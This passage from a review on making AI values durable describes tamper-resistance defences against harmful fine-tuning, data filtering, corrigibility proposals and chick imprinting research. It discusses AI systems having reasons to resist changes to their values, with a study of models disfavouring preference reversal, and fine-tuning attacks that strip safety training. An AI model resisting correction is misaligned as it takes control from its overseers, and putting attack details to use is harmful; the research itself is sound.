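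The method also raises the model's starting error on harmful examples, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. A third part of the training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The procedure took 500 steps and used 4,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless examples. Wang and colleagues reported that SEAM models stayed almost harmless under light attacks and collapsed under heavy ones. They also reported that, when not attacked, the models kept their ordinary abilities and could still learn legitimate tasks.

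The two directions oppose each other at the weights the developer releases, but this may not last once further training changes the weights. Zloczower and colleagues tested CTRAP, which has the same aim as SEAM, but not SEAM itself. In the Zephyr run, the model became very harmful but lost only about an eighth of its measured ability.

### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

The defences described so far try to block access to something the model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed text related to biological weapons before pretraining. A program first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. In the milder version of the filter, a small classifier then reviewed flagged documents in the last part of the training data and kept those it judged harmless. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total.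 Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, then tried to teach them the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much training as the best defences added after pretraining withstood. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text.

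This is the strongest resistance in any of these experiments, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of what the models saw in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands, but they expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power. Filtered models can also use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. Adding false biology documents to the training data, which the researchers had hoped would strengthen the defence, brought no clear benefit.

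Filtering individual words from the training data may be more effective than filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. With word filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The effect grew with model size. Restoring medical ability after word filtering took 13 times as much text as after a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge from a trained model.

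After the same refusal training, the word-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that it could do this despite its lack of medical knowledge because it only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. It was poor at finer distinctions, such as telling neurology from infectious disease.

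Filtering training data harms a model more when more related material is removed along with the target. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares filtering with a method that steers unwanted knowledge into one part of a network during training and then deletes that part. On subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, the loss was equivalent to losing 7 per cent of training compute for a mild filter, 38 per cent for the deletion method and 67 per cent for a strict filter. The harm from filtering may also grow with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough computing power, models did best on unfiltered data. However, that study tested filters for quality, which remove much more data than a narrow filter for one dangerous subject.

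The most important limit of filtering for values is that it can make a harmful capability hard to instil, but nobody has shown that it does the same for a harmful value. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these models were not consistently harder to corrupt. This is probably because a laboratory procedure consists of precise facts found in few documents, while a model can learn to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests without any rare information. Emergent misalignment from insecure code also suggests that models can learn harmful dispositions without such information.

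### Durability and correction

A value that resists bad retraining also resists correction by the developer, because training works the same way whoever runs it. Suppose a developer hardens a model's honesty and later finds that it treats tactful silence as lying. The correction will meet the same resistance as an attack. If the model was built to break under retraining, a correction that resembles an attack could ruin the model. Even a value that was right at first may need to change. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that people will learn new facts that alter their view of what a well-aligned AI should do, especially if AI transforms the conditions they live in.

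A model that acts to protect its values poses a further danger. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes, because a changed AI would no longer pursue them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models how they ranked futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models more strongly disfavoured reversals of strongly held preferences. The study measured stated preferences and did not find that the models actively resisted changes to their values.

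The most common reply is to make openness to correction, which AI researchers call *corrigibility*, the value that lasts. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a system is corrigible if it cooperates when its developers or users intervene to correct it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes making corrigibility the model's central aim. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead proposes a small set of separate values, on the grounds that ordinary training combines everything into one score and so can't guarantee that the model will put obeying the off switch ahead of finishing the task. It offers a proof that this design works if the humans in charge are reasonably vigilant.

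Hudson removes the agent's motive for resisting updates. The agent scores each action by the reward it would expect if it could prevent all updates at no cost, so actually preventing one gains it nothing. It also looks only at the immediate action, so it has no reason to plan ahead to protect its goal. This produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models given the goal in a prompt. Because the language models were only prompted, the result doesn't show whether a trained disposition would survive later fine-tuning.

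These proposals could stop a model from working against its developers, but they don't make its weights any easier to change. Even a perfectly cooperative model could need an enormous amount of retraining to lose a deeply embedded mistake. Corrigibility also doesn't protect an open-weight model from misuse, since a model that accepts correction from whoever controls it will accept harmful correction too. If developers instil corrigibility only through fine-tuning, it will presumably be as elastic as any other value. If they make it durable but get it slightly wrong, for instance about whose corrections the model should accept, the error will also be hard to remove.

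A more practical reply is to keep an unhardened copy. Developers apply TAR and SEAM at the end of training, so they can correct the earlier version, harden it again and release the result. This does not fix copies that people have already downloaded. It is also much less useful for values learned from the pretraining text, which are the most secure by Ji and colleagues' argument but also the most expensive to correct, since doing so could require a new pretraining run.

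Developers can avoid much of the conflict by making dangerous capabilities hard to instil and leaving values easier to change. If they filter out too much training data, they can supply the missing knowledge to trusted users in documents, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, without retraining the model. This option has the best experimental support, but it does not make good values last.

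## Imprinting and the timing of early training

A developer who wants a value to last can choose when to introduce it, as well as how much data to use. *Filial imprinting* is the best-known case of early learning with lasting effects. A newly hatched chick or duckling follows a conspicuous object, normally its mother, and learns what it looks like. From then on it stays near that object and avoids unfamiliar ones. A chick can learn this just by seeing the object, whereas a rat learns about a taste because illness follows it.

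### An inborn pull and a learned attachment

Chicks are drawn to some objects more than others. Gabriel Horn and other researchers showed this by studying the IMM, a small region of the chick's forebrain that stores the memory of the imprinted object. McCabe (2019) recounts in *Visual Imprinting in Birds* that damage to the IMM abolished chicks' preference for a coloured box or cylinder but only weakened their preference for a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the presumed ancestor of domestic chickens. Some other part of the brain therefore had to be drawing them to the fowl.

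To find out what attracted the chicks, researchers took the stuffed fowl apart and showed them the pieces in different positions. The head and neck mattered most, and later experiments narrowed this down to the natural arrangement of the eyes and mouth. Inexperienced chicks also approach a stuffed duck and even a stuffed polecat, a predator. McCabe suggests that such a broad preference could be useful in places with more chickens than predators.

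Chicks are also drawn to things that move like animals. Points of light on a walking animal's joints are enough to show its movement in the dark. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) reviews experiments in which newly hatched chicks preferred this pattern of lights to one showing the same animal rotating stiffly. The chicks also preferred objects that started moving by themselves to objects that moved only after something hit them.

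These preferences need no experience of hens, but they need some stimulation. A chick develops the preference for the fowl if it is handled a little between about 10 and 40 hours after hatching, but not if it is left undisturbed in a dark incubator. Imprinting induces the preference for animal-like motion. Miura, Aoki and colleagues (2018), in *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*, studied this effect in chicks they had trained with a rotating red toy, which does not move like an animal.

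The psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson named the two systems CONSPEC and CONLERN. CONSPEC holds a rough specification of what a parent looks like and directs attention to anything that fits it. CONLERN then learns the features of the particular individual. Morton and Johnson applied the terms to human infants, who follow face-like patterns within hours of birth.

Researchers measure what a chick has learned by letting it choose between the familiar object and a new one. The *preference score* is the percentage of its approach movements that go towards the familiar object, so 50 means no preference and 100 means the chick approached only the familiar object. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) describes an experiment in which chicks first chose between a red box and a blue cylinder, and experimenters then showed each chick the one it had liked less. After two hours of exposure, the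 average score for that object had risen from 39.8 to 73.0.

Chicks can imprint quickly, but a preference formed quickly is easier to weaken. Fifteen minutes with the box or the cylinder produced a preference that lasted at least two days, and an hour produced about the same score. The longer training made a difference only when the experimenters showed the chicks the other object the next day, which weakened the preference less in chicks trained for an hour.

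The memory also depends on what happens in the hours after training. In another experiment, chicks saw the red box for two hours. Some then rested in the dark from the fifth to the eleventh hour after training began, and the experimenters disturbed their sleep for the next six hours. These chicks averaged a score of 84.8. Chicks that were disturbed first and rested afterwards averaged 56.2, which was not reliable evidence of imprinting.

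Young birds can learn an abstract relation between objects as well as the objects' appearance. Ducklings that had spent about half an hour with a pair of objects of the same shape later preferred other matching pairs, even when all the shapes were new, while ducklings that had seen two different shapes preferred mismatched pairs.

### When the sensitive period opens and closes

Konrad Lorenz, the Austrian zoologist who made imprinting famous in the 1930s, held that it was possible only during a short critical period and was irreversible. Later experiments confirmed that timing matters, but showed that imprinting can sometimes happen outside that period and can sometimes be reversed. Researchers now usually speak of a *sensitive period*, a stage of development when a certain kind of experience has an unusually large and lasting effect.

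In chicks, the sensitive period for imprinting runs from about the first to the third day after hatching. Its start depends partly on developmental age. Ducklings' readiness to imprint was closely related to the time since they began developing as embryos. The thyroid hormone T3 is also important for imprinting in chicks. According to *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching*, the level of T3 in the brain begins to rise on the fifteenth day in the egg and peaks just before hatching. Imprinting makes more T3 flow from the blood into the brain, and chicks fail to imprint if experimenters block this flow.

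The hormone can also reopen the period. Chicks four to six days old usually cannot imprint, but *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* reports that they can about half an hour after an injection of T3. However, injected hormone cannot extend the period beyond about ten days after hatching.

Imprinting itself largely determines when the period ends. A chick that has become attached to one object avoids others, so it has little chance to learn about them. If a chick meets nothing suitable, the period lasts a few days longer, as *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3* notes. McCabe points out that a chick may still be able to learn about a new object it avoids. Imprinted chicks that at first avoid a second object can eventually imprint on it too.

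Imprinted chicks can even come to prefer a second object to the first. In one experiment, chicks imprinted on either a green or a blue ball and then spent a long time with the other one, which reversed their preference. A later experiment found the same reversal, but after three days of isolation the chicks again preferred the first object. In a third experiment, the first object regained its advantage whichever of the two it was, which ruled out the possibility that the chicks had forgotten both objects and fallen back on an inborn preference for one of them.

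Lorenz was therefore wrong that imprinting cannot be reversed, but he was right that the first attachment has a special status. The chicks' return to it resembles the way fine-tuned models revert towards their pretrained behaviour, except that the models revert only after further training, whereas the chicks did so after three days alone.

### Chicks and networks on the same visual diet

Experimenters can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches, so they can give a neural network nearly the same input. Justin Wood raised 35 chicks alone in chambers where the only object was a virtual one on a screen. For the first week, it rotated back and forth through 60 degrees, so each chick saw it from a limited range of angles. In the second week, Wood showed the object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on another. The chicks chose the original object 79 per cent of the time when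 they saw it from familiar angles and 69 per cent of the time when the angles were new, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded what an agent moving around in it would see. They then trained image networks on 10,000 of these pictures from each rearing condition, without labels. To test a network, they froze its weights and trained a simple classifier on its internal activity to tell the two objects apart. The best networks did about as well as the chicks, even when the classifier was trained on views of each object from only one range of angles.

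In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked how much of this ability came from the networks' design. They used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. Adding layers to such a network builds in more assumptions about space before training. The table shows how often the classifier recognised objects from angles it had not been trained on.

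| Network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from successive frames | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The largest network was already good at the task before training and gained little from learning. The smaller ones started near chance but learned much more. A built-in bias can therefore replace some experience, but this task does not require a strong one. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, got similar results with vision transformers, which lack the convolutional networks' assumptions about space. The transformers scored 7.3 percentage points lower than convolutional networks trained the same way, but still matched the chicks.

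The comparison also shows that chicks learn from a lot of visual data. If an animal's visual system learns from ten images a second, as some researchers estimate, a newborn takes in the equivalent of 80,000 training images in about four hours, including sleep. Wood's chicks had a week to learn, and they saw their only object from a huge number of positions as they moved around.

In most of these tests, the classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects, which the chicks never had. Pandey and colleagues therefore ran a version without labels, in which a network had to reconstruct pictures after seeing only one object. It reconstructed that object more accurately than the unfamiliar one, and so did three of four transformers. This is closer to what the chicks did but still tests only recognition. The networks had no tendency to follow the object, and the researchers stopped the networks'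 learning before the test, so the results cannot show whether learning a first object makes a second one harder to learn.

*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment with chicks, which tested whether contrary evidence could override an early bias. The researchers raised four chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind another, and four in a world where it came out from behind the same screen. Both worlds were equally predictable, and the chicks saw thousands of these events in their first four days.

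When the object later disappeared and did not come back, all eight chicks spent more of the first minute near the screen it had gone behind than near the other one. Over the full two minutes, the average preference was 2.29 times the variation between chicks in the natural world and 2.00 times in the unnatural one. These figures are rough because each group had only four chicks. But in the unnatural world, a learner that only picked up the regularities in its input should have gone to the other screen.

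The expectation that objects persist is therefore a better model than imprinting for a value that withstands contrary training, since chicks can change their attachments. However, chicks raised with objects that jump about in plain view develop an impaired sense of object permanence. Wood and colleagues speculate that the expectation resists contrary training partly because of critical periods, which they think may begin before hatching.

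### Does it matter when a model gets its safety data?

The idea that neural networks also have sensitive periods goes back at least to 2019, when Alessandro Achille and colleagues trained image networks on blurred pictures before switching to sharp ones. If the blurred phase lasted too long, the networks never fully caught up, even after much more training on sharp pictures. Turning the early pictures upside down did much less lasting harm. These were small networks learning to classify pictures, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about values in language models.

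For language models, researchers have begun to vary when safety data enter pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful web text to explain the danger, for example as a conversation between a parent and a child, and used this material from the start of pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) kept the same material but changed when training on it began.

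The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using four schedules. One included safety material from the beginning, two started with only harmless text and added the safety material after 20 or 60 per cent of training, and the fourth used only harmless text throughout. The safety material included rewritten texts and examples of refusals. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also inserted a special marker at random in about 5 per cent of positions in the harmful texts, so that the model would learn to associate the marker with harm.

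When the models generated text in the ordinary way, those that started the safety material at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest, and those that never received it were the least safe. The same two schedules did well after standard instruction training. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at 20 per cent gave the best protection.

The result was different when Sam and colleagues used the marker to steer the output. Their method generates ten possible continuations at once and discards the half that seem most likely to lead to the marker. Models that had seen the marker from the beginning were then generally the safest. Their internal activity also separated harmful from harmless text most cleanly. However, the models that started at 20 or 60 per cent were better at resisting an attack that adds specially optimised text to a harmful request.

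Timing had little effect on general ability. Average scores on seven standard tests were 37.2 per cent for the earliest start, 36.7 and 35.6 per cent for the two later starts, and 36.1 per cent for the models trained without safety material.

If language models had a sensitive period like a chick's, the earliest start should have given the most durable safety, but under ordinary use it did not. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models that started earlier also saw more safety material. This makes the result more striking, because the models that saw the most were not the safest. They hypothesize that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety.

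However, the design cannot isolate a sensitive period, because every schedule that introduced safety material kept it until the end of pretraining. A direct test would give each model the same amount of safety material in a single block, placed early, midway or late. All the models would then get the same fine-tuning. The late block would end well before fine-tuning began, so that recency did not give that group an advantage.

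### The stage at which a model's opinions settle

The stages after pretraining differ in how much they change a model's values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through supervised fine-tuning and then training on people's preferences. At regular intervals, the models answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral on the topic, and agreed with human checks on 92 per cent of a sample of 100 answers.

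Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers early and substantially. When Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was near its highest level within the first 9 per cent of that stage. Training on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. These changes match the data, since 72 per cent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive, although neither dataset was meant to teach opinions.

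Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later preference training usually changes little, but their figures are more mixed. Across three topics and three training algorithms, 21 of the 27 reported changes were no larger than 0.13. However, one algorithm, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27, which is not negligible compared with the 0.38 from supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers suspected that preference training did little because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets express similar values and differ mostly in style. To test this, they wrote a new dataset in which one answer to each of 9,453 prompts supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were marked as preferred, an algorithm called DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 0.53. SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO, the classic algorithm for learning from human feedback,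 did not change it.

A model's opinions can therefore still change after supervised fine-tuning, if the data has a clear contrast and the algorithm allows the change. PPO penalizes moving away from the model's earlier behaviour, and when Bhatia and colleagues weakened this penalty, the opinions moved further. The study did not cover pretraining, and it measured opinions through answers to questions, not through conduct.

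### Hormones, learning rates and the order of the data

Evolution sets the timing of a chick's sensitive period, and the hormone that opens it begins to rise before the chick has seen anything. A language model has no such built-in timetable, so if early training affects it more, this is because of how the developers run the training. They commonly make large adjustments to the weights early in a stage and smaller ones later. They also decide the order of the data, and later training can alter what the model learned first. Bhatia and colleagues always put supervised fine-tuning before preference training, so their results cannot show how much of fine-tuning's influence comes from its position.

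The likeness is closer in how the period ends. In 1994, Patrick Bateson and Horn built a small network that reproduced many features of imprinting, including a sensitive period that imprinting brings to an end. McCabe describes how several recognition units in the model compete to respond to an object. The unit that happens to be most active when the object first appears strengthens its links to the object's features and suppresses the other units. A link grows stronger when both ends are active and weaker when only the receiving end is active.

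In Bateson and Horn's model, links strengthen four times as fast as they weaken. An experiment with chicks supports this choice. The chicks spent 120 minutes with one object, and some then spent 180 minutes with a second. The experimenters tested the first object against a new one to see how far the old links had weakened, and against the second object to see the combined effect of weakening and new learning. From the difference they estimated a ratio of 4.3 to 1, although this assumes that the model is right about how chicks learn.

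The period closes in this network because early learning interferes with later learning, not because of a clock or hormone, and a designer could use the same principle. But a developer can also raise the learning rate again at any time, much as an injection of T3 reopens the period in a chick, with no equivalent of the chick's ten-day limit.

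## How a built-in signal can attach to a concept not yet learned

A chick has an inborn template for things the chick can see, and a rat readily learns to link tastes with illness. Honesty and another person's welfare have no particular look or taste, and neither a newborn brain nor an untrained network represents them yet. A designer who wants a built-in bias towards them first has to find something to attach the bias to.

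### Why genes may be unable to point to an idea

The alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, begins with a designer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably form a concept of a tree during training. Before training, however, nobody can tell which parts of the network will hold that concept, or in what form, so nobody can write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the AI thinks there are. Turner argues that genes are in the same position with respect to the brain:

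1. Concepts such as death or social status belong to a model of the world that each person learns, probably in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.
2. The cortex probably starts with random connections, so a concept has no predictable location or form there.
3. To make people react to a concept directly, genes would have to specify a circuit that is active when a person thinks of it and inactive otherwise.
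4. Genes cannot specify such a circuit without a predictable place to connect it.

If this is right, genes can't directly make people fear death or reward them for thinking about their family. The senses are an exception, because the nerve cells that leave the eye are in predictable places. Genes could connect a detector for cute faces to those cells and have it trigger a reward. Turner accepts that genes help shape the whole adult brain, much as a developer shapes a network by choosing the training algorithm and data. But on this view, genes mostly specify simple things, such as the layout of the learning system and its sources of reward, and people learn to care about others.

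A commenter on *The heritability of human values* notes that humans have about 25,000 genes and roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. The commenter guesses that it would take thousands of lines of code to describe the inborn reward circuits, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult likes or wants. These figures make it unlikely that genes specify most adult values, but genes could still specify a few important ones.

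The second premise is open to doubt. According to The Transmitter's *Reverse engineering neural circuits*, brain circuits vary greatly in their local design, their specialised cells are connected in stereotyped ways, and even flexible behaviour benefits from some inborn structure in the brain's representations. Turner replies that the argument doesn't need a completely random cortex. People blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet they care about other people. One critic answered that the layout of brain areas reveals little about the computation they perform. That may be so, but a gene that connects a circuit to a fixed place still depends on the layout.

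Other critics disputed the fourth premise, suggesting that genes might store a few rough examples of a concept and a later process could search the grown brain for the neurons that respond to them most. Death, for instance, could be identified as whatever follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves its victims powerless. Turner thinks such schemes sound plausible but would probably fail in practice, and that most of these clues are as hard to locate in a brain as death itself. *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* raises the possibility that genes could also specify operations on circuits that have already learned something, such as copying a structure from one region to another.

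The exception for the senses might also cover bodily signals. Animals regulated hunger and avoided danger long before they had a cortex, and one critic argues that the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from these older systems. Its concepts would then be tied to inborn reactions from the start. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off bodily fear. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. The example isn't such evidence, because people may have learned to fear weapons from experience or stories.

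Part of the disagreement is about the word "directly". One critic considers it too vague and would measure how much of the information about a person's values comes from the genes and how much from the environment. Another would look for a gene whose only noticeable effect is to change how its carriers think about, say, seeking power. Either result would show how much influence genes have, but a designer needs to know the mechanism to copy it.

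Turner puts the chance that genes have direct access to several interesting mental events at 3 per cent, down from earlier estimates of 4 and 8. The latest reduction was partly due to a 1950s argument that chicks' pecking, which Konrad Lorenz considered innate, develops from movements they make in the egg. This is weak support, since pecking is a movement and not a concept. Turner's argument is strongest against a circuit that looks for a concept at a fixed location, and it doesn't exclude indirect methods. Quintin Pope, whose discussions with Turner helped lead to the essay, expects that genes use some indirect methods and that AI developers will be able to use similar ones.

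### Learning about hands from moving objects

Infants learn to recognise hands and follow another person's gaze in their first months. Hands are hard to learn from images alone because they vary in shape and rarely stand out. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) describes a program that learns both skills from a much cruder signal, called a "mover event".

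The program divides each video frame into small squares. It registers a mover event when a square is still for two seconds, motion enters and leaves it within a second, and the square is then still again but looks different. This usually happens when a hand picks something up or puts it down. The program can detect these events without a concept of a hand or even of an object.

Whenever the program detected a mover event, it saved the surrounding patch of the image as a probable picture of a hand. Ullman and colleagues compared this with other ways of choosing patches.

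| Cue for choosing patches | Share of 2,500 patches that showed a hand |
|---|---|
| Mover events | 64.7% |
| Any strong motion | 16.8% |
| Features typical of people | 1.8% |
| Visual prominence | 0.5% |
| General object detector | 0.2% |

They then trained a standard image classifier on the patches from mover events. When it identified something as a hand, it was right 97 per cent of the time, but it found only 2 per cent of all the hands. To find more, the program followed each detected hand for up to two seconds to collect pictures of it in other positions. It also learned where hands usually are in relation to the face and arms. The program learned new body positions from hands it recognised by shape, and new shapes from hands it recognised by position. After three rounds it did almost as well as a program trained on manually labelled hands.

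About a third of the first examples were wrong, but the classifier became much more accurate than the labels it learned from, presumably because the hands looked alike while the errors varied. A crude detector can therefore be enough if the intended concept is what most of its examples have in common.

The program also used this signal to learn to follow gaze. People tend to look at an object as they take hold of it, so at the start of each mover event the program stored a picture of the person's face and the direction from the face to the event. It could then estimate where a new person was looking almost as accurately as human observers. Infants also see their own hands, but images of one's own hands were a poor substitute for mover events. At the same 2 per cent detection rate, a classifier trained on those images was right about 15 per cent of the time when tested on freely moving hands.

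The videos came from a stationary camera and mostly showed actors at a table, and Ullman and colleagues gave the program a ready-made face detector. The experiment shows that a built-in signal can work, but infants may learn in some other way. Ullman and colleagues suggest testing whether infants who often see a mechanical device move objects come to expect the same things of it as they do of hands. If they do, that would support the theory and show how a crude detector can attach to the wrong thing.

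### An inborn teacher in the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed that much of the brain learns in a similar way. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out with random connections. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains specific inborn circuits and supplies the rewards. It also has crude senses of its own. According to the magazine Asterisk, one region, the superior colliculus, can respond to motion, faces and threats before the cortex has learned what a face is.

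Byrnes thinks that predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, connect the learning subsystem to the steering subsystem. Each receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. Learning strengthens the connections that improve the prediction and weakens the others. In one of Byrnes's best-developed examples, an inborn circuit triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the situation is otherwise safe, as when a parent tickles a baby. The predictor for laughter learns which patterns in the cortex come before this signal. As the child grows up, these can include patterns that represent jokes and social awkwardness, which the inborn circuit could not recognise by itself.

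Attaching a built-in signal to a learned concept works much like conditioning. The steering signal is the outcome, and any pattern in the cortex can become a cue for it. Rescorla and Wagner's equation could train a simple predictor of the signal from these patterns. Genes would only have to send the right signal to a predictor with connections from much of the cortex, so they would not have to locate the concept.

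However, such a predictor learns to forecast the inborn detector's output, including its mistakes. Suppose a child's inborn distress detector responds only to crying. The child may generalise from crying to other signs of suffering, but whenever someone suffers silently, the detector does not respond, which trains the predictor not to respond either. Concern for silent suffering could then extinguish. A workable version of the theory has to explain when the inborn signal stops correcting what the child has learned.

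Some evidence supports a detailed inborn teacher. Asterisk cites circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company, and about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron in the fruit fly that send signals to different compartments of its learning centre. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. But these regions also regulate functions such as hunger and body temperature, which may need many cell types anyway, and none of these findings directly tests the predictors. Asterisk describes the details of the theory as far from validated.

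Byrnes has since focused on what he calls the "compassion / spite circuit". *Social drives 1* divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward: Sympathy, Approval, Schadenfreude and Provocation. Byrnes believes the circuit also underlies much of people's pursuit of status and respect for norms. In the discussion of *Social drives 2*, a reader objected that a reward for approval can explain why people keep enforcing a norm, but not how they began. A wish to prevent harm might explain how they began punishing harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as dressing unfashionably. Byrnes agreed that this was a good criticism and suggested that such customs first arise from non-social causes.

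The writer Jacob Cannell offers a similar solution, *proxy matching*, in a comment on Turner's essay. Genes specify a simple circuit that roughly picks out the right thing at a certain stage of development. A learned circuit that tends to be active at the same time becomes linked to the simple one and gradually takes over. In imprinting, the simple circuit might detect any large thing that moves and stays nearby. For empathy, it might detect facial expressions, wide pupils and tones of voice, which would help the brain find its learned concept of another person's feelings.

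Cannell acknowledges that the method is reliable only when the early environment is fairly normal, and cites chicks that become attached to a human as an example of the failure this predicts. Turner objects that the imprinting examples all involve things an animal can sense, which genes can already access. Turner can't think of a proxy that would reliably become linked to a concept like being cheated, and nobody in the discussion gave a detailed answer. The values that AI developers care about are more like the concept of being cheated than the concept of a mother hen.

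Cannell and Byrnes agree on the general mechanism but not on how much of it is inborn. Cannell thinks children learn to seek status because it gives them more control over their surroundings, whereas Byrnes thinks there is a separate inborn drive for status. If Cannell is right, a designer might need to copy only a few simple drives, but if Byrnes is right, researchers first have to identify many circuits that nobody has yet described.

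### Finding a word in an unknown font

A beaver that people had raised from infancy built a "dam" in their house out of household items. This would be hard to explain if genes specified exactly what a dam or a branch looks like. Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024) use this anecdote in *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* to introduce the general question of how a designer can build in a concept without knowing what form it will take in the learner's senses. They devised a small version of the problem for a neural network.

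The network sees a long series of pictures, each showing one letter of English text. It has to detect when they spell the made-up word "fnord", which is so rare that it may never appear in training. Nobody tells the network which letter a picture shows, or whether two pictures show the same letter. The main test uses handwritten capitals and lower-case letters, and the researchers scramble the pixels of every picture in the same way, so knowledge about shapes doesn't help. Sorting the pictures by appearance doesn't solve the problem either, because an "a" often looks more like an "o" than one "z" looks like another. Even with the best matching of groups to letters, sorting put only 29 per cent of the pictures in the right group.

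The only built-in knowledge of English the network uses in training is a table of how often each letter follows each other letter. For example, "h" follows "t" about 14 per cent of the time. Training uses pairs of successive pictures. The network first gives a probability for each letter the first picture might show. Together with the table, these give a prediction for the second picture:

d(y) = sum over all letters x of [probability that the first picture is x] × [frequency of y after x]

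The network also looks at the second picture itself and gives each letter j a probability e(j). The *loss*, the number that training tries to make small, compares the two:

loss = −average of log( sum over letters j of d(j) × e(j) / E(j) )

Here E(j) is the total of e(j) over all the second pictures in the batch, so e(j) / E(j) is one picture's share of everything the network classifies as letter j. The whole sum is the probability of picking the correct second picture out of the batch using only the prediction.

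Suppose a batch has four second pictures, and the network labels two "h", one "e" and one "a", all with full confidence. If the prediction for one of the "h" pictures gives "h" a probability of 0.8, the chance of picking that picture is 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4. If the network gave every picture the same label, the chance would be 1/4, the same as guessing, and the loss for this picture would be 1.39 instead of 0.92. The network therefore can't get a low loss by labeling every picture "e".

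The method relies on the order of letters in English, which stays the same in any font. In the training text, "h" and "l" are about equally common, so a network given only letter frequencies could confuse them without penalty. With the table, confusing them makes the predictions worse, because "h" often follows "t" and "l" rarely does. One of Turner's critics had made a similar suggestion about the brain, that the relations between concepts might be predictable even if their locations are not.

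Pickett and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs instead of handwriting, so that pictures of apples stood for "a" and pictures of aquarium fish for "b".

| What the network had | "Fnord", handwriting | "Fnord", photographs | Single letters, handwriting | Single letters, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-pair frequencies | 99.9% | 85.5% | 82.1% | 23.8% |
| Single-letter frequencies | 64.1% | 56.1% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
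| A label for every picture | not tested | not tested | 82.3% | 33.4% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

On handwriting, the network recognised letters almost exactly as well as the same network trained with labels. It detected the word more reliably than it recognised single letters because the detector combines evidence from five pictures. The method also worked for 2,000 other letter sequences, with an average accuracy of 99.1 per cent on handwriting.

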